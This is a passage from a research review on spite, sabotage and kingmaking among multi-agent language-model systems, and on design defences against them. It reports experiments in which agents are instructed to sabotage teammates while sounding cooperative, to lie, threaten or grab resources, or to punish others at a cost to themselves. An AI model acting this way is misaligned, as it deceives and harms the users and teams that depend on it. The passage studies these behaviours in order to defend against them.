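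Punishment games measure something closer to revenge or fairness. In *Outraged AI* (2025), a model or a person watches someone divide 30 points with a third party. The observer has 10 points and can pay a price, which varies by round from 0 to 9 points, to cut the divider's earnings to nothing. If the divider kept 27 points, paying 9 implies an α of at least ⅓ towards the divider. Rounds with a price of 0 test what the observer does when harm is free. *Outraged AI* concludes that language models put emotion before cost when they enforce fairness.

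Models also vary widely in their stated willingness to punish. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) asked ten models to reflect on debates they had taken part in. Among the winners, o3 always refused to punish the losers, while Grok 4 refused only 1.3 per cent of the time. The models made these statements after the contest, so they are weaker evidence than a choice that leaves the model worse off.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried to separate models' preferences from their mistakes. They gave three models 15 kinds of one-off choices and three games about shared resources, with 500 scenarios per game. Their method estimates how much weight a model gives to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment, and how often it chooses at random, repeats itself or looks only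 one step ahead.

All three models gave their partner's money about as much weight as their own in the one-off choices, but almost none in the games. A developer who relied on the one-off choices would expect far more generosity than the models showed in the games.

This method can't detect a wish to hurt the partner, because the weight on the partner's payoff can't go below zero. It can detect a preference for unequal results, but the models showed almost none. If their weight on the partner's payoff really is close to zero, they resemble the self-interested players of game theory, who are indifferent between options that give them the same payoff. They could then act as kingmakers without any spite. This is an inference, because none of the games had three players competing for a single win.

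### Telling a preference from an error

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, shows how easily an error can look like spite. He tested twelve models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In one test, a model had to accept or refuse offers of 10 to 50 points out of 100, and a refusal left both sides with nothing. Two models refused almost everything. Fairness can't explain refusing an even split, and spite can explain it only if α is above 1.

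Bin Tareaf then changed the rules so that refusing an offer earned a model 40 points. A model that correctly maximized its points would refuse anything below 40 and accept anything above it. The only model that switched from refusing to accepting at 40 was also the only one trained to reason. Another model accepted every offer under both sets of rules, even taking 10 points when it could have had 40. Most of these models' refusals are therefore poor evidence of their preferences.

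Reversing the order in which two actions were listed lowered one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points and another's by 40. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that rescaling all the payoffs also changed how often models cooperated, though this shouldn't affect a player with stable preferences. A convincing test of spite should therefore reorder the options, rescale the payoffs and vary how much payoff the model gives up to do harm. A spiteful model should keep choosing harm when only the presentation changes, and choose it less often when it has to give up more.

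Bin Tareaf also tested costly punishment in a four-player public goods game. After each round, a player could give up one point to take three from another player. In human experiments, this raises contributions. Among the nine models he could compare, it lowered final contributions in four, by as much as 53 per cent of the points each player had available. Typically, at least one player used punishment in 97 per cent of runs, and the models that used the most points on it tended to show the largest falls in contributions. Kramár and colleagues' sanctioning agents kept order in Diplomacy, but they punished only players who broke contracts.

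Errors can also look like generosity. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft on one family of models, Teo (2026) found that the models' contributions in a public goods game stayed flat or rose from round to round, while people's contributions fell. The models didn't cut back even when told which round was the last. A generous player would also keep contributing, but Teo concludes that the models weren't reasoning back from the end of the game.

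### One bad member in a team

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, put four agents in charge of a shared resource, such as a fishery, for up to 12 rounds. In some runs, they instructed one agent to be uncooperative. The table shows how many rounds the resource lasted on average:

| Model | All four cooperative | One uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
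| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

One uncooperative agent could ruin a group that would otherwise have managed well, but the weakest model's groups collapsed in the first round even without one. Most of the uncooperative agents were selfish rather than spiteful. They took too much, lied, made threats or grabbed resources early. The exception punished others even though doing so left it worse off. It did the least damage because it acted only when another agent took too much.

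In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) studied saboteurs whose messages sounded cooperative. Teams of four agents had three minutes to make soup in a simulated kitchen. In most episodes, one agent had secret instructions to misbehave about 30 per cent of the time. One type of saboteur said it would do a job and then did something else. Another took over its teammates' jobs. The third left half-finished ingredients on out-of-the-way tables.

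Teams running GPT-5.4-mini made an average of 7.4 soups without a saboteur. The average fell to 6.0 with the first type of saboteur, 6.3 with the second and 4.7 with the third. But teams running the smaller GPT-5.4-nano made 4.6 soups without a saboteur. A low score therefore can't show whether a team has a spoiler or is just bad at the task.

Identifying the saboteur did not ensure that a team recovered. With the third type, a teammate named the right agent in 97 per cent of episodes, but a teammate named it and described the problem in the same message in only 31 per cent. Teams recovered best from the first type, often because a teammate took over the job instead of arguing about it.

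Heo and colleagues then told the agents to identify whoever was causing a problem. Over 30 episodes per condition, this instruction raised output with the third saboteur from 2.7 soups to 4.8. Without a saboteur, it lowered output from 8.0 to 5.0, because agents stopped work to blame one another for ordinary delays. On these figures, the instruction raises average output only if more than about 59 per cent of teams contain that saboteur.

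A faulty agent can also stop a group from reaching a decision. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) added between one and four faulty agents to a group of eight honest ones. The faulty agents rarely got the group to agree on a bad answer, but they often prevented any agreement. Groups with only honest agents also frequently failed to agree, so the faulty agents did not cause all of the failures. The study tested only one kind of faulty behaviour.

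The way agents are organised also affects how much harm their mistakes do. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) summarises experiments in which Huang and colleagues inserted mistakes into agents' work. Performance fell by 5.5 per cent in a hierarchy, compared with 10.5 and 23.7 per cent in two other structures. These results favour having some agents supervise others, though a faulty supervisor could presumably do more damage than a faulty subordinate.

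*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) found that human groups withstood disruption better than groups of language-model agents at every level tested. Communication helped the agents, but they still did badly when disruptions were both frequent and severe.

All these teams worked in simulations, and researchers wrote the bad members' instructions or inserted their mistakes. The experiments show how much damage a spoiler can do, but not how often one would appear in ordinary use. They also don't cover markets with real money, where users like Ann would have the most to gain from a false goal.

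### What risk assessments cover

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, surveys what can go wrong when AI agents interact. It noted that groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare but already traded million-dollar assets. The report describes three kinds of failure: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude when they should compete.

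Kingmaking doesn't fit easily into these categories. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as an outcome that could be better for someone without being worse for anyone else. If Cal's agent decides whether Ann or Ben wins a contract, neither outcome meets this definition, because improving it for one of them would make it worse for the other. The agent's choice could count as collusion if it secretly cooperates with the winner, but not if it chooses on a whim. Spite counts as conflict when it leaves everyone worse off, as when two bargainers refuse a deal that both need.

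To address the motives behind spoiling, the report recommends changing training data and methods to reduce vengefulness and the habit of treating every situation as zero-sum. But it warns that changing agents' goals may not be realistic when self-interested companies develop the agents independently. A developer that makes its own agent less spiteful therefore still has to prepare for spiteful agents built by others.

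The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, which draws on a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, concludes that current governance frameworks can't deal with risks that arise between agents from different developers.

### Making harm cost something

Designers can try to write rules under which nobody can hurt others without also hurting themselves. The spite-free auctions described earlier do this, but they sometimes sell to someone other than the highest bidder. The evidence for them is a mathematical proof rather than a trial with AI agents, and the result may not hold for agents that learn. In a companion study, Kolumbus and Nisan found that users can gain by misreporting their values to learning agents in a second-price auction, even though honesty is the best strategy for a person bidding directly.

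A small penalty may not deter a spoiler, either. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, most models still punished others when they had to give up one point to take three from someone else. Stopping an agent with α = 0.1 from causing a $1,000 loss would take a penalty of more than $100.

One way to collect such a penalty is to hold a deposit. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The user isn't spiteful but has no reason to care about the empty tables if cancelling is free. If the assistant books 30 tables with a $10 deposit on each, and the user keeps one booking, cancelling the rest costs $290. People who cancel for good reasons would also pay.

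Deposits also require someone to decide who is at fault. Wongkamjan and colleagues' automatic measure of broken promises was wrong about half the time, and a system that relied on something like it would often punish honest agents. Faulty agents would also lose their deposits, which might encourage their owners to fix them but wouldn't prevent the first mistake.

Penalties and bad reputations have little effect on an agent that can return under a new name, so designers may also need to verify identities. Hammond and colleagues list infrastructure for agents and privacy-preserving monitoring among the areas that need work. Besides the risk to privacy, an agent that can recognise others can also favour its friends and hold grudges. The poker experiments used aliases partly to prevent this. Kramár and colleagues showed that recognising an offender helps within a single game of Diplomacy, but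 deposits and lasting identities for deployed agents are only proposals in this report.

### Limiting what one agent can decide

Another approach is to let agents keep their odd goals but give each one less power. Suppose nine agents vote on a proposal and one of them is a spoiler. If the other eight vote independently, the chance that the spoiler's vote decides the result is:

| Yes votes needed | If each of the others votes yes 90% of the time | If each of the others votes yes 50% of the time |
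|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 27% |
| 6 | 3% | 22% |
| 7 | 15% | 11% |
| 8 | 38% | 3% |
| 9 | 43% | 0.4% |

When all nine agents must agree, the spoiler can often block a proposal that nearly everyone supports. Requiring only a simple majority almost removes that power, but it lets the spoiler decide more than a quarter of votes when each other agent is equally likely to vote yes or no. The best threshold therefore depends on how often honest agents disagree. The deadlocks in *Can AI Agents Agree?* are a reason to avoid unanimity, but the study didn't compare these voting rules. The calculation also assumes that the other agents make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if they are copies of the same model.

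Teams can also limit a bad member's influence by controlling whose messages each agent relies on. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) proposes that each agent score the reliability of the messages it receives instead of trusting the sender's stated confidence, since an unreliable agent can claim to be confident but can't directly set the score that others give it. The paper combines this scoring with a communication network designed to limit how far a faulty agent's influence can spread.

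Having agents check one another's work has stronger experimental support. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, agents added to challenge or review others' answers corrected up to 96.4 per cent of the errors that faulty agents had made. Reviewers can find a mistake in a calculation, but there may be no error to find when a kingmaker chooses between two equally valid proposals.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) points out that larger teams communicate more, use more computing and energy, and can do worse on tasks whose steps depend closely on one another. Performance also fell in Heo and colleagues' kitchen, where agents told to look for culprits made less soup when there weren't any.

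### Keeping losing agents interested

Designers can also make sure an agent always has something left to lose. Suppose Ann's agent will earn $100 for winning a contract unless Cal's agent spoils it. If Cal's agent has already failed at its own task, it loses nothing by spoiling the contract. If it would forfeit a $2 payment for finishing properly, it will spoil the contract only if it values each dollar Ann's agent loses at more than 2 cents (an α above 0.02). Raising the payment to $20 raises that threshold to 0.2.

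The designer has to make this payment on every job, including those that nobody would have spoiled, which leaves less money to reward success. If Ben would gain $100 from Ann's failure, he could also offer Cal more than $20 to cause it. The Diplomacy scoring systems that give more points to small survivors use the same idea, and players' complaints suggest that these incentives matter. None of the studies described here tested such payments with deployed agents.

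### Training with varied partners

Developers can also prepare an agent for spoilers by training it with them. This may help because agents that do well with familiar partners can do badly with unfamiliar ones, as Leibo and colleagues' Melting Pot tests show. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents with a wider range of partners. They also discuss agents that learn to steer others towards cooperation, but as of early 2025, researchers had demonstrated this only in fairly simple environments and not with language-model agents.

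An agent that prepares for many kinds of opponent can do less well against any one kind, as Sturtevant and Bowling found with Spades. It may also learn to handle the spoilers its developer chose for training but still fail against one with a different goal. Training with spoilers may also make the agent too suspicious of ordinary partners. Developers can check for this suspicion by testing the trained agent in groups with no spoiler, as Heo and colleagues did in their kitchen experiment.
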